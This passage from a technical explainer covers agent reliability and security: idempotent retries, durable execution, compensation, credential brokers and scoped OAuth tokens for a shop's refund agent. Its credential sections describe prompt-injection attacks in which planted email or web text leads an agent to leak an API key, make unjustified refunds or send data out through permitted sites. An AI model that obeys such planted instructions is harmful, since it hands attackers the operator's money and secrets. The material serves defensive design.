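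A ledger without access to the service can also fail by allowing duplicates. Sah and colleagues tested a local journal that recorded every call but could neither query the service nor reverse anything. After a lost reply, it retried a limited number of times. It produced duplicates in 51.67% of trials, compared with 53.33% for retrying without a journal. Like Xu's runtime without reconciliation, which stopped instead of resending, it couldn't determine what had happened. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* similarly found that, even with a durable ledger, a crash between the effect and its receipt caused a duplicate when the service didn't suppress repeats.

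### What durable execution replays and what it reuses

Developers don't have to build all of this themselves. Workflow engines such as Temporal resume interrupted tasks from a saved history, a technique called durable execution. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, does something similar with saved copies of the agent's state, called checkpoints.

When Temporal restarts a workflow, it reruns the code from the beginning but returns saved results instead of executing those steps again. LangGraph loads the last checkpoint and reruns the interrupted part of the program from its first line. In either system, the shop's refund might look like this after a crash.

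| Step | At the moment of the crash | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides on a 40-dollar refund | Result saved | Reuses the decision without calling the model |
| Code looks up the order | Result saved | Reuses the order details |
| Code calls the payment API | Started, no result saved | Calls the API again |
| Code emails the customer | Not started | Sends the email for the first time |

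The third step may run twice because the engine can't save the result at the same instant the refund happens. *Agent libOS* cites a formal guarantee for such engines that excludes external calls for this reason. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) notes that common agent frameworks rely on the tools' own idempotency keys and on compensating actions to handle effects outside the workflow.

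The code should therefore create the key in an earlier step, so that the engine saves it and returns the same key after the restart.

Saving the model's decision is just as important. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that replay assumes a program makes the same choices every time, but a language model may not. If the engine ran the model again, the model might choose a 45-dollar refund or store credit, and the old key would no longer match. The paper therefore proposes logging every model output and tool response. It also suggests an alternative to replay, in which a new agent receives the list of partial effects and works out how to finish the task. This alternative is an untested proposal, and the new agent would still need the ledger to know which effects are certain.

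### When the API accepts no key

If a service doesn't accept keys, what the code can do depends on what else the service offers.

Some services support conditional writes, which let the caller attach a condition to a change, such as "close this ticket only if it is still at version 7". When the first request succeeds, the ticket moves to version 8, so any repeat fails. A repeat that arrives after the customer has reopened the ticket also fails, because the version is still higher than 7. A condition on the ticket's status, such as "close this ticket only if it is open", is weaker because it would let a late repeat close the reopened ticket.

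In Xu's trials, such a condition allowed a case to change state only if it was in the right earlier state. In each set of 50 trials with a lost or delayed response, the simpler runtimes repeated all 16 alerts and all 17 ticket updates, but none of the 17 conditional changes. These runtimes had no keys or ledger, so only the target's check prevented the repeats.

A failed condition doesn't show who changed the record. The agent's own first request may have done it, or a colleague may have edited the ticket. The code has to read the record to find out, but a model may just try again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a preprint, tested agents after a runtime had blocked a write that was no longer safe to make. Agents that learned only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, tried the write again after 48.2% of blocks. When they also saw the authoritative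 state, the rate was 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message explained that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when the message named the condition and the value found. The runtime blocked these retries too. But if a system checks only the version number, an agent could fetch the new number and successfully send a second refund.

Many services have a field for a note or an order reference, and the code can put the ledger entry's number there. During recovery, the caller can then search for "R-17" rather than for any 40-dollar refund on the order. This distinguishes the agent's refund from one that a colleague made, and it tells apart two refunds of the same amount. But it doesn't prevent a repeat, because the service doesn't require the reference to be unique, so two requests with the same one can both succeed.

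**Status queries.** *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes queries by whether they report the current state or the history of one attempt, whether they lag behind recent changes, and whether their answers are final. "No refund on this order" can be accurate while a refund is still in a queue, but if the answer is "Request R-17 ended without effect", the code can safely send the refund again because that answer is final.

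**Escalation.** If a write has no key and its request may still be in flight, resending it isn't safe even if a query finds no record of it, so the code may have to hand the problem to a person. Zhu and colleagues list what that person needs: the requests already sent, the known effects, the outcomes still possible, the remaining work, the permitted next steps, and the time and money already spent. For the shop's refund, the note might read: "The 40-dollar refund R-17 was sent once, at 10:00, and got no reply. It wasn't visible at 10:15 but could still arrive. The customer hasn't been told yet. Ask the payment company whether R-17 is closed before sending another." Passing the problem on doesn't finish the refund, so the ledger entry should stay open until the manager resolves it.

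Choosing among these options is harder when a task has several steps, because waiting for one uncertain step can use up the time for another. Zhu and colleagues compared ways to choose in 37 simulated cases. They counted a case as complete only if the available evidence showed that all the work was done and that no late request could spoil it. A planner that searched several moves ahead completed 28 cases, the same number as each of three simpler sets of rules.

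Zhu and colleagues gave two small language models the same evidence in 58 paired runs, with code blocking any unsafe action. The models completed 9 runs on their own and 30 when the planner also recommended the next step. The preprint doesn't test advice from the simpler rules, and the models had only eight tries per run with very short outputs. Stronger models might need less help, but the result suggests that a fixed recovery procedure is worth having even when a model reads all the evidence.

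### What compensation can and cannot repair

Once a duplicate has happened, the remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Suppose an agent charges a customer 60 dollars twice and then refunds one charge. She ends up paying the right amount, but the second charge may have pushed her account into overdraft, and the shop may have paid a processing fee on it. An extra email is worse because nobody can unsend it.

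Database researchers have long organised compensation with sagas, which break a long task into steps and pair each step with an action that reverses it. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to groups of language-model agents. If a task consists of operations *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, and *Tⱼ* fails, the system runs the compensating actions

*Cⱼ*₋₁, *Cⱼ*₋₂, ..., *C*₁.

In one example, a failed flight reservation triggers the cancellation of the related hotel and train bookings. The cancellations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

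The sequence leaves out *Cⱼ* on the assumption that a failed operation changed nothing, but an operation that times out may have succeeded. If the flight reservation went through despite timing out, the system would cancel the hotel and the train and leave the customer with the flight still booked. The system therefore has to find out whether *Tⱼ* succeeded before it starts to compensate.

A compensating action can also time out. If the agent refunds the duplicate 60-dollar charge, gets no reply and sends the refund again, it may return both charges and leave the shop unpaid. A compensating action therefore needs its own ledger entry and, where possible, its own key. *Agent libOS* also requires separate authorization for it, which makes sense because permission to charge a card doesn't imply permission to pay money out.

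Agents often lack the information they need to compensate. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that the standard hints on MCP tools don't directly specify the reverse action, who may carry it out, what it costs or how long it remains possible. Researchers have also rarely addressed the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

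### Holding back what cannot be undone

Several research systems reduce the need for compensation by delaying irreversible actions until the rest of the task has succeeded. In *Atomix*, an adapter around each tool sorts the tool's effects into three main classes. The system carries out reversible effects immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It buffers effects such as changes to local files in a temporary area. It holds irreversible effects, such as emails, until the whole task commits. When an agent books a trip, the system makes the reservations immediately but holds the confirmation email. The agent receives a message that the email is queued, so it has no reason to report that the email was sent.

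Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with workflows that tried to send an email and then had to be abandoned, for example because a later tool failed. They gave each method 500 chances to send an email that should not have gone out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 of 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 of 500 |
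| *Atomix* | 0 of 500 |
| *Atomix* with the email labelled as reversible | 300 of 500 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older transaction techniques also sent no wrong emails once the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. The result is therefore better evidence for holding emails back than for *Atomix* in particular, and it depends on a programmer labelling the tool correctly.

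The advantage was less clear in a test of recovery on customer-service tasks, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. *Atomix* completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly and restoring a checkpoint completed 16 (53%), while the other methods completed at most 7%. The preprint doesn't claim exactly-once execution across crashes, and its prototype runs in a single process.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, holds outside actions in an outbox, a durable list, and releases them only after checking the whole task. The researchers tested it on 45 workflows they designed themselves, in which individually reasonable steps added up to a harmful result, such as a secret from a log ending up in a chat message. *Cordon* stopped all 45 before any harm, while adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14. *Cordon* also undid failed local changes in a median of 4.17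 milliseconds. The tests did not cover duplicate payments.

The crash recovery in *Cordon* is more relevant to interrupted refunds. After a crash, actions still waiting in the outbox stay there, and cancelled actions stay cancelled. The system resends an action only if it has evidence, tied to the action's idempotency key, that the first attempt didn't complete. Without that evidence, it records the action's destination, the content's origin and the last known status for an audit or compensation. If the crash came partway through running commands, a person has to review the task.

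An outbox also can't make two outside services act together. Suppose a task ends with a bank transfer and an email to the recipient, both irreversible. The system can hold both until everything else is ready, but it must then release one before the other. If the transfer goes through and the email keeps failing, the task is half finished. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that software above the tools cannot prevent this unless the services support a joint commit. When this happens, *Atomix* stops after a limited number of retries and records which action went out and which failed, so that an operator can finish the task.

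## Why keep API credentials out of the model's reach?

The action ledger holds an idempotency key for every refund. Letting the model or even a stranger read one does little harm, because the key is useless without the shop's credential. An idempotency key causes trouble mainly when it changes between attempts at the same refund.

Many API credentials are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If the agent included the shop's payment credential in an email to a customer, she could use it from her own computer to refund every order she had placed. To stop her, the shop would have to revoke the credential, which would also cut off every other program that used it.

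Saving an idempotency key in a database is enough to keep it unchanged, but keeping a credential secret is harder because an agent routinely copies text from one place to another.

### How a credential spreads

Suppose the developer of the shop's agent puts the payment credential in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads in every conversation, so that the model can add it to requests. The harness sends the prompt with every turn and saves the conversation in case of a crash. If the conversation gets too long, the model may write a summary that includes the credential. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists other places where copies collect, including execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, code that the agent writes, and error messages. The credential can reach several of these places before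 the agent makes its first refund.

Moving the credential out of the prompt helps less than it seems to, because each of the usual alternatives has its own leaks.

| Where the credential starts | How a copy gets out | Where the copy ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or chat message | The harness saves and resends the conversation | Transcripts, summaries and the agent's memory |
| Environment variable | A script prints its settings while someone looks for a bug | The model's context and the run's logs |
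| File in the agent's workspace | The agent opens the file or copies a line into its code | The model's context and the code repository |
| Command-line argument | The harness logs the command, or another program lists running commands | Logs and other programs on the machine |
| Request to a service | The service repeats the request's headers in an error message | The tool's result, which the model reads |

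The second row is the least obvious. Programmers often add a line that prints a token to check that signing in works. This is fairly harmless on a programmer's own screen, but a harness captures whatever a tool prints and gives it to the model as the result. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a skill (a package of written instructions and code that an agent can install) that printed the user's Google access tokens in this way.

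Once a credential is in the model's context, the model can include it in any later tool call, such as a web search, a support ticket or a message to a subagent. Coding agents can also write it into a program and publish the program. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 3.2% of the 2025 public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude Code commits were about twice as long for much of the year, which may explain part of the gap, and by December their leak rate had fallen to about the human level. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it has an interest in reporting high leak rates, although the December figure runs against that interest.

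### Why an instruction to keep the secret is not a barrier

The developer could tell the model in the prompt never to reveal the credential, which would probably stop most leaks to customers who simply ask for it. But no code enforces this instruction, and other text the model reads could outweigh it. For example, a customer's email may contain a prompt injection that presents the credential as something the model should send.

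Models refuse many such requests, and newer ones may refuse more of them. However, a bearer token has to leak only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 hostile emails gets the credential. This figure assumes the attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, since attackers learn from failures and an operator may notice the pattern. Still, a support agent can't avoid the attempts, because it has to read whatever strangers send it.

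Chen and colleagues tested how planted text affects 3,156 real skills with suspicious credential handling, running them in Claude Code with mock credentials. Each skill ran three times on ordinary material and three times on material with an added instruction, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key. With the added instruction, 328 skills showed signs of a leak in at least one of three runs. Of these, 72 were malicious skills that also leaked without it. Another 237 had leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs, so ordinary testing would probably have missed most of them. The other 2,828 skills showed no sign of a leak under attack, but the researchers made only three attempts per skill.

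Defences designed to stop prompt injection don't yet do so reliably. Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) in which none of ten defences was robust. An operator can also search outgoing text for the credential. This catches accidental copies, but it can miss a secret that the model has spelled out, split or encoded.

A credential can also leak without any mistake by the model. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious repository extract data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed that the repository was trustworthy. Rashidi checked the flaw against the US government's vulnerability database, where the entry does not report a known theft. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. It was in the program around the model, so better instructions to the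 model would not have prevented the leak.

### How many agent tools expose credentials

Chen and colleagues sampled a random tenth of the skills on a large marketplace, searched their text and code for credential handling, ran the suspicious ones and reviewed the results by hand. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of MCP servers in a public registry, based on patterns in their code. GitGuardian counted secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub.

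| Study | What it examined | Credentials exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 agent skills | In 520 skills (3.1%) |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | Registered MCP servers | In 99 servers (0.69%) |
| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files published in 2025 | 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 worked when checked |

The skills study also counted leaks that appeared only when the software ran, so the percentages don't show that skills are four times as risky as MCP servers. GitGuardian's total can't be converted to a rate because it has no denominator, and about 91% of the secrets weren't confirmed as working. Credential exposure still looks common enough to matter, though most published tools don't have an obvious leak.

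Printing was the main cause of leaks in the skills study. Of the 520 affected skills, 437 leaked credentials through carelessness and 83 were malicious. The 437 had 1,371 separate problems, of which 1,007 (73%) were credentials in printed output or similar messages. Such a leak puts the credential in the model's context, but an attacker still needs a prompt injection, a shared transcript or access to the logs to get it.

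Credentials written directly into code are worse because anyone who downloads the code has them. Chen and colleagues found them in 107 skills. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found published MCP servers whose code contained working keys for language-model services, which a stranger could use to run up charges on the owner's account. According to GitGuardian, quick-start instructions for popular MCP servers encourage this habit by showing users how to put an API key in a configuration file that they may then publish along with their code.

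Deleting an exposed credential from the code doesn't undo the leak. After developers removed credentials from the skills that Chen and colleagues reported, the credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are other people's copies of the code. Only revoking the credentials would have made them useless. GitGuardian rechecked credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026.

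Credentials are also exposed outside public code. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports that an audit of the organisation's own agents found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user on the machine could read, and in the agents' workspaces. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry figure that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. If one of those agents leaks the key, the service's records may not show which agent leaked it, and revoking the key cuts off every agent that uses it.

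Attackers collect credentials from these places. In November 2025, a campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2 planted malicious code in packages that JavaScript programmers install. The code searched each machine for secrets and published what it found. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 affected machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Based on the counts on GitGuardian's website, 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, but the full report gives a figure of about 30%.

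Most of these machines were automated build servers, and the attack didn't target agents in particular. But an agent with a shell on such a machine can read the same files as the malicious code, so a successful prompt injection could expose many of the same secrets.

### What a credential broker does with a request

A credential broker is trusted code that holds credentials and adds them to requests, so the model never sees the credentials. It could handle the 40-dollar refund as follows.

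1. The model outputs a tool call with the order number, the amount and a handle such as `shop-payments`. The handle tells the broker which credential to use but contains no part of it.
2. The broker identifies the session that sent the call and checks that this session may use the handle.
3. It checks the destination, the method and the arguments. The request has to go to the payment company's refund address, and the amount can't exceed what remains on the order.
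4. It fetches the credential and adds it to the request, which the model can no longer change.
5. It sends the request over an encrypted connection. If the reply redirects it to another site, the broker doesn't send the credential there.
6. It removes any secrets from the reply and returns the confirmation number to the model.

The checks have to come before the credential. Otherwise, a manipulated model could name the attacker's own server as the destination, and the broker would deliver the credential to it. If the model reveals the handle, an outsider gains nothing, provided that the broker accepts calls only from the shop's own sessions. (The broker is also a convenient place to attach idempotency keys.)

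Removing secrets from the reply is the least reliable step. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy for sandboxed agents that masks some secrets in replies, including copies in several common encodings. Docker warns that the proxy can't recognise every transformation, such as a secret split across two fields, and that it doesn't inspect some kinds of connection. Where possible, a broker should return only the fields that the task needs. A refund reply with only a status and a confirmation number has no field for a credential, but a programmer has to choose those fields for every action.

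Some API replies contain a new credential by design. When a program signs in through OAuth, a common system for giving one program access to an account on another, the service replies with a token. Docker's proxy normally keeps the token on the host machine and gives the sandbox a placeholder. If developers turn this off for a particular tool, the real token enters the sandbox.

Kenney and colleagues tested a broker sold by their company, Corvic. Code inside the agent's sandbox requested the current user's account from GitHub without supplying a credential and got a valid response. The researchers then searched for the credential in the sandbox's environment variables, in common file locations and in the request as the code had prepared it. They also sent requests to "echo" sites, which return whatever they receive, and to an unrelated API, to see whether the broker would add the credential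 there too. All 16 checks passed.

The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. But 16 checks that a vendor chose for its own product can't show that the broker is secure in general. The checks didn't cover redirects or a compromised destination, for example. In the one reported failure, a connection to an economic data service didn't work because the broker put the credential in a header, while the service expected it in the web address. No credential leaked, but the mistake shows that each service needs its own correct settings.

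### Tool servers, outgoing proxies and token vaults

A broker can run in several places. In the simplest version, a tool server holds the credential and offers the model a few named actions, such as "refund an order". An outgoing proxy instead lets the agent write ordinary web requests and adds the credential to each request as it leaves the sandbox. A token vault stores the credentials for either one.

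| Design | What the agent sends | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | A named action with arguments | It can check what an action means | Someone has to write each action |
| Outgoing proxy | A web request without a real credential | Existing programs keep working | It usually has to decrypt the traffic |
| Token vault | Nothing, if only trusted code can reach it | Operators can replace credentials in one place | It needs other code to use the credentials safely |

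A tool server gives the shop the most control. If the server has no action for creating new payment accounts, the model can't create one through it, even if the credential would allow it. The server can also interpret 40 as an amount of money and compare it with the order. But like any trusted code, it has to run where the model's commands can't reach it.

Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* notes that a server that uses one credential for all its callers can also give them too much authority if it doesn't distinguish between their roles. An intern's agent might then be able to do everything the finance manager's agent can. Trend Micro considers it safest in theory for the client to keep a token in a vault and pass it to the server. The client is the program that connects to the server, so the model still doesn't need to see the token.

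An outgoing proxy works well for coding agents, which use many existing programs. In Docker's version, the sandbox contains only a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value if the request is going to an approved site. For custom secrets, Docker replaces the placeholder only in specified headers, never in the request body. This limits where the real value can go, but a service that expects a password in the body needs another solution. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar design by the cloud company Vercel, in which a firewall adds credentials at the edge of the sandbox's network.

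Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the service, and Anthropic's guide to secure deployment explains that an ordinary proxy can't see or change an encrypted request. To add a credential, the proxy has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again, so the operator has to install a certificate that makes programs in the sandbox trust the proxy. Some programs ignore the proxy setting and try to connect directly, so the operator also has to block or redirect those connections. An agent can avoid the decryption step by addressing its requests to the proxy instead of the service. In *Caging the Agents*, which uses this arrangement, a small proxy beside each agent holds the credentials and limits the rate, destination and size of requests.

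A vault doesn't protect credentials that the agent can fetch from it. Anthropic's hosted service keeps its vault behind a proxy, as described earlier. For Git, it instead uses the access token to copy a repository into the sandbox at the start, then connects the token to Git so that the agent can download and upload code without handling the token. But if a token is part of a repository's address, Git normally stores it in a plain-text file. A model with a shell could read the token there unless something outside the sandbox adds it.

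### When a manipulated agent uses the broker

Programs can use some credentials without ever holding them. With SSH, a system for secure connections between computers, a program called an SSH agent can hold a private key and sign with it on request. Docker lets programs in a sandbox use an SSH agent on the host machine, so they can request signatures but can't read or copy the key.

An attacker who controls the model can also request signatures, and can misuse any other broker in the same way. Suppose an email to the shop contains a prompt injection that leads the agent to refund an order that arrived in perfect condition. The session is allowed to use `shop-payments`, the destination is correct and the amount is less than the order's total, so the broker adds the credential and sends the request. A good idempotency key only ensures that the unjustified refund isn't repeated.

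When a program with authority acts on instructions from someone who has none, computer scientists call it the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy that Kenney and colleagues cite. Hiding the credential doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to see it.

Anthropic's deployment guide points out that an agent can also send data to any site the proxy allows. If the shop's agent is allowed to write to a document-sharing service, a manipulated model might copy customer addresses into a document that the attacker can open. Restricting the agent to approved sites doesn't prevent this if the attacker has an account on one of them.

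Even so, misuse through a broker is usually easier to contain than theft.

| Question | Stolen credential | Manipulated agent behind a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker use it? | From any computer, unless the service restricts this | Only through the shop's broker |
| For how long? | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Until the session ends or the shop stops it |
| For which requests? | Everything the credential permits | Only those that pass the broker's checks |
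| Who has a record? | The service | The service and the shop |

GitGuardian's figure for 2022 credentials shows how long a credential can keep working before someone revokes it. Anthropic warns that in its own system, someone who stole the tokens could also start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work, so the attack would no longer depend on the original agent.

The comparison is less reassuring for actions that are quick and permanent. If the agent can send 500 refunds in a minute, the shop may not notice until the session is over. Kenney and colleagues rated the risks before and after adding their broker, multiplying likelihood by impact on a scale up to 25. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, and even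 the people who sell the broker judged that it gives little protection against excessive permissions.

### Checking what the model asks for

The main answer to misuse is to check each request more closely. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several systems that do this. *Progent* checks each tool call and its arguments against rules, and asks for approval before loosening them. *ToolFence* also checks where sensitive values came from and whether the calls stay within a budget.

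Checking where a value came from may be more useful to the shop than checking the value itself. Another customer's order number looks valid to the payment company, but the broker can reject it because it didn't come from the account of the customer in this conversation. Better still, the code can look up the customer's orders and let the model choose only among those. It can also send refunds only to the card used for the purchase, and stop the agent once the day's refunds reach a limit. With these restrictions, an attacker who controls the model can do far less with it.

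For riskier actions, the broker can also require the kind of approval described earlier, which covers one exact request. In *SUDP*, another system in the survey by Zhou and Zhang, the custodian that checks the approval also holds the credentials, so the model can't see them or change what the person agreed to.

These checks can confirm that the order included a mug, but not whether the mug arrived broken. They may also miss harm that results from several calls that are each acceptable on their own. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer records and to send emails, but not to email the records to a stranger. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read information doesn't imply permission to pass it on, so the broker may have to track the data after the first call.

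Another answer is to give the broker weaker credentials. If the payment company will issue a token that can only make refunds of up to 50 dollars, the damage stays limited even if the broker's own checks fail. Anthropic's engineers doubt that narrow permissions are enough by themselves, because they think a narrow token depends on an assumption about what Claude can't do with it, and that assumption gets weaker as the model improves.

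That is a good reason not to leave a narrow token in the sandbox, but it isn't a reason to give the broker a broad one. The same doubt applies to the broker's rules, because a more capable model may find harmful combinations of permitted calls that the programmer didn't expect. An operator therefore needs both a narrow token and broker rules, since the service enforces the token's limits even when the broker has a bug, and the broker can check details that the service doesn't have.

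### Many secrets in one place

A broker also gives attackers a more valuable target. In an invented example, a company has 20 credentials on 20 separate machines, and each machine has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. The company loses an average of 0.4 credentials a year. If a broker holds all 20 and has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the average loss is only 0.2, but a single break-in loses all 20. The lower average loss disappears if the broker is less secure than the machines it replaces.

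Attackers have reached central credential stores. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets belonging to Spaces, its application-hosting service. The company advised affected users to replace their credentials. As Kenney and colleagues point out, the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret. It also wasn't a case of a model revealing one. But users who had kept credentials out of their code still had to replace them.

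GitGuardian's security researchers found a similar danger at Smithery, a popular service that lists and hosts MCP servers. A flaw in how Smithery built its software exposed a token with far too many permissions. The token let the researchers run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers, which gave access to the API keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian reported this as a vulnerability, not as a theft. The token belonged to Smithery, so customers could not have prevented the problem by configuring their own servers more carefully.

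The same thing can happen without any AI. According to GitGuardian, in October 2025 criminals copied 28,000 repositories from a system that Red Hat's consultants used for client work. The files included API keys and database passwords, and the theft affected about 800 organisations. The criminals claimed to have used the stolen credentials to enter clients' systems. Like a credential broker, Red Hat's system had come to hold other organisations' secrets, but it lacked the protections that a broker should have.

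Operators can reduce this risk by dividing the credential store. If payments and email have separate brokers, a break-in at the email broker doesn't expose the payment credential. A small proxy beside each agent, as in *Caging the Agents*, avoids a single point of failure, but if every proxy holds the same credentials, the number of copies goes up again. It is safer to give each proxy only the credentials its agent needs.

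Short token lifetimes also help, because a token that expires in an hour is of little use to someone who finds it in a log file a month later. They help less if an intruder gets into the broker. The broker needs lasting proof of its identity to obtain a new token every hour, and an intruder who can use that proof can obtain new tokens too.

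## How narrowly can a credential be limited to one agent's task?

The credential behind the shop's broker probably allows far more than refunding a broken mug. An account-wide payment key often lets its holder create charges, read customer records and refund any order, and it works until someone revokes it. The agent only needs to refund 40 dollars on one order, once, in the next few minutes.

A credential's scope is the set of limits it carries. The leaked Smithery token described earlier had very few. For the refund, the shop can set seven limits.

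| Limit | For this refund | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Create a refund | OAuth scope or rich authorization request |
| Resource | Order 1182 | Rich authorization request |
| Receiving service | The shop's refund service | Resource indicator |
| Amount | 40 dollars | Rich authorization request |
| Lifetime | Ten minutes | Expiry time in the token |
| Holder | The shop's broker | Proof of possession |
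| Number of uses | One | A record that the service keeps |

### The worst loss under each limit

Suppose the shop has 10,000 refundable orders of 120 dollars each, or 1.2 million dollars in all, and the payment company accepts 60 refunds a minute. An attacker who controls the agent sends refunds as fast as possible. Let *B* be the money within reach, *m* the largest refund per call, *r* the number of calls per minute and *t* the number of minutes the credential keeps working. The worst loss is

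*L* = min(*B*, *m* × *r* × *t*).

With an account-wide key, *t* is however long the shop takes to notice. At 120 dollars a call, the attacker can refund every order in under three hours. With a ten-minute token capped at 50 dollars a call, the worst loss is 50 dollars × 60 calls a minute × 10 minutes = 30,000 dollars. That is a fortieth of the loss from refunding every order, but 600 times the 50-dollar cap, because the cap applies to each call and not to the total.

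Each row in the next table adds one limit to those above it.

| Limit added | Worst loss in refunds |
|---|---|
| None (account-wide key) | 1,200,000 dollars |
| Refunds only | 1,200,000 dollars |
| Ten-minute lifetime | 72,000 dollars |
| 50 dollars per refund | 30,000 dollars |
| Order 1182 only | 120 dollars |
| 40 dollars in total | 40 dollars |

Restricting the token to refunds doesn't change these figures, but it stops the attacker from creating charges or reading customer records. Limiting it to one order helps much more than the cap on each call, because the payment company won't refund more than the customer paid. The attacker could still make refunds of 50, 50 and 20 dollars. Emails and gift cards have no such limit, so the shop needs to cap the total or the number of calls.

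A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a cap on each call. A signed token doesn't change as the agent spends money, so the broker or the service has to keep a running total. It also has to check and update that total in one indivisible step, or two simultaneous refunds could each pass the check but together exceed the limit. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called *Bounded Agents* that tracks a session's history and budget, but its guarantee depends on the system deciding on one request at a time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

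The limit on total refunds should also apply to the whole task, not to each token. A ten-minute lifetime stops a thief who has copied one token. But if the broker fetches a new token whenever the old one expires, a manipulated agent can keep issuing refunds of up to 50 dollars and get through all 10,000 orders in a little over eight hours.

### How OAuth sets the limits

In OAuth, an authorization server issues an access token to a program, which presents the token to an API. OAuth uses "scope" in a narrower sense, to mean a list of short labels in the token, such as `refunds:create`. Each service defines what its labels mean.

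Labels work for broad actions but not for amounts or individual orders. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an IETF standard also known as RFC 9396, give the example of a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant, which a label can't express well. Their standard adds a field called `authorization_details`, where a program describes the permission it wants as structured data. The shop's request could look like this:

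```
{
  "type": "shop_refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "locations": ["https://refunds.shop.example"],
  "identifier": "order-1182",
  "maxAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "40.00" }
}
```

The standard defines the first four fields, but `maxAmount` is invented. The refund service would have to define it and decide whether 40 dollars limits each refund or their total. The authorization server must reject a request that contains a field it doesn't recognise. This is safer than silently ignoring the field, as a service may do with an idempotency key.

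A request can still grant more than its author intended, because every action listed in an entry applies to every kind of data listed there. If one entry lists "read" and "write" as actions and "orders" and "refunds" as data, the agent may read and write both. To let the agent read orders and write refunds but nothing else, the program needs two separate entries.

A resource indicator, defined in RFC 8707, limits where a token works. The program puts the service's address in the `resource` parameter, and the authorization server records the intended service in the token's audience field, `aud`. Without this limit, a token labelled `read` might work for both an email service and a file store. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) warns that a request for several services and several scopes asks for every scope at every service. Three scopes at four services make 12 permissions, so a separate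 token for each service is safer.

Proof of possession ties the token to its holder. Under RFC 9449, the broker creates a private key and a matching public key, and the token contains a fingerprint of the public key. The broker signs a short proof for every request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But the proof covers the request's method and address, not its body, so it doesn't restrict any amount specified there. It also doesn't stop a manipulated agent from asking the broker to sign a proof.

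OAuth has no general field for the number of uses. A token can carry a unique identifier, but the service has to remember which identifiers it has already accepted. (Some payment tokens do work only once, which complicates retries.)

Many services offer only broad labels, so the shop may not be able to get a token as narrow as the one above. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes that MCP standardises as coarse. Even where a service supports detailed requests, a program has no standard way to find out which fields the service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one but is still a draft. Until services can issue narrower tokens, the broker has to enforce the missing limits itself.

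### A token that names the user and the agent

Suppose Dana, who works in customer support, asks the agent to refund the mug. The agent needs a token that lets it act for her. The shop can use the token exchange that Jones and colleagues define to get one as follows.

1. Dana signs in and receives a token. Its `sub` (subject) field contains her identity, and its `may_act` field says that the refund agent may act for her.
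2. The broker sends this token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, along with an `actor_token` that identifies the agent. It asks for the scope `refunds:create` at the refund service.
3. The authorization server checks the broker's identity and both tokens, and confirms that `may_act` names this agent.
4. It issues a new token for the refund service.
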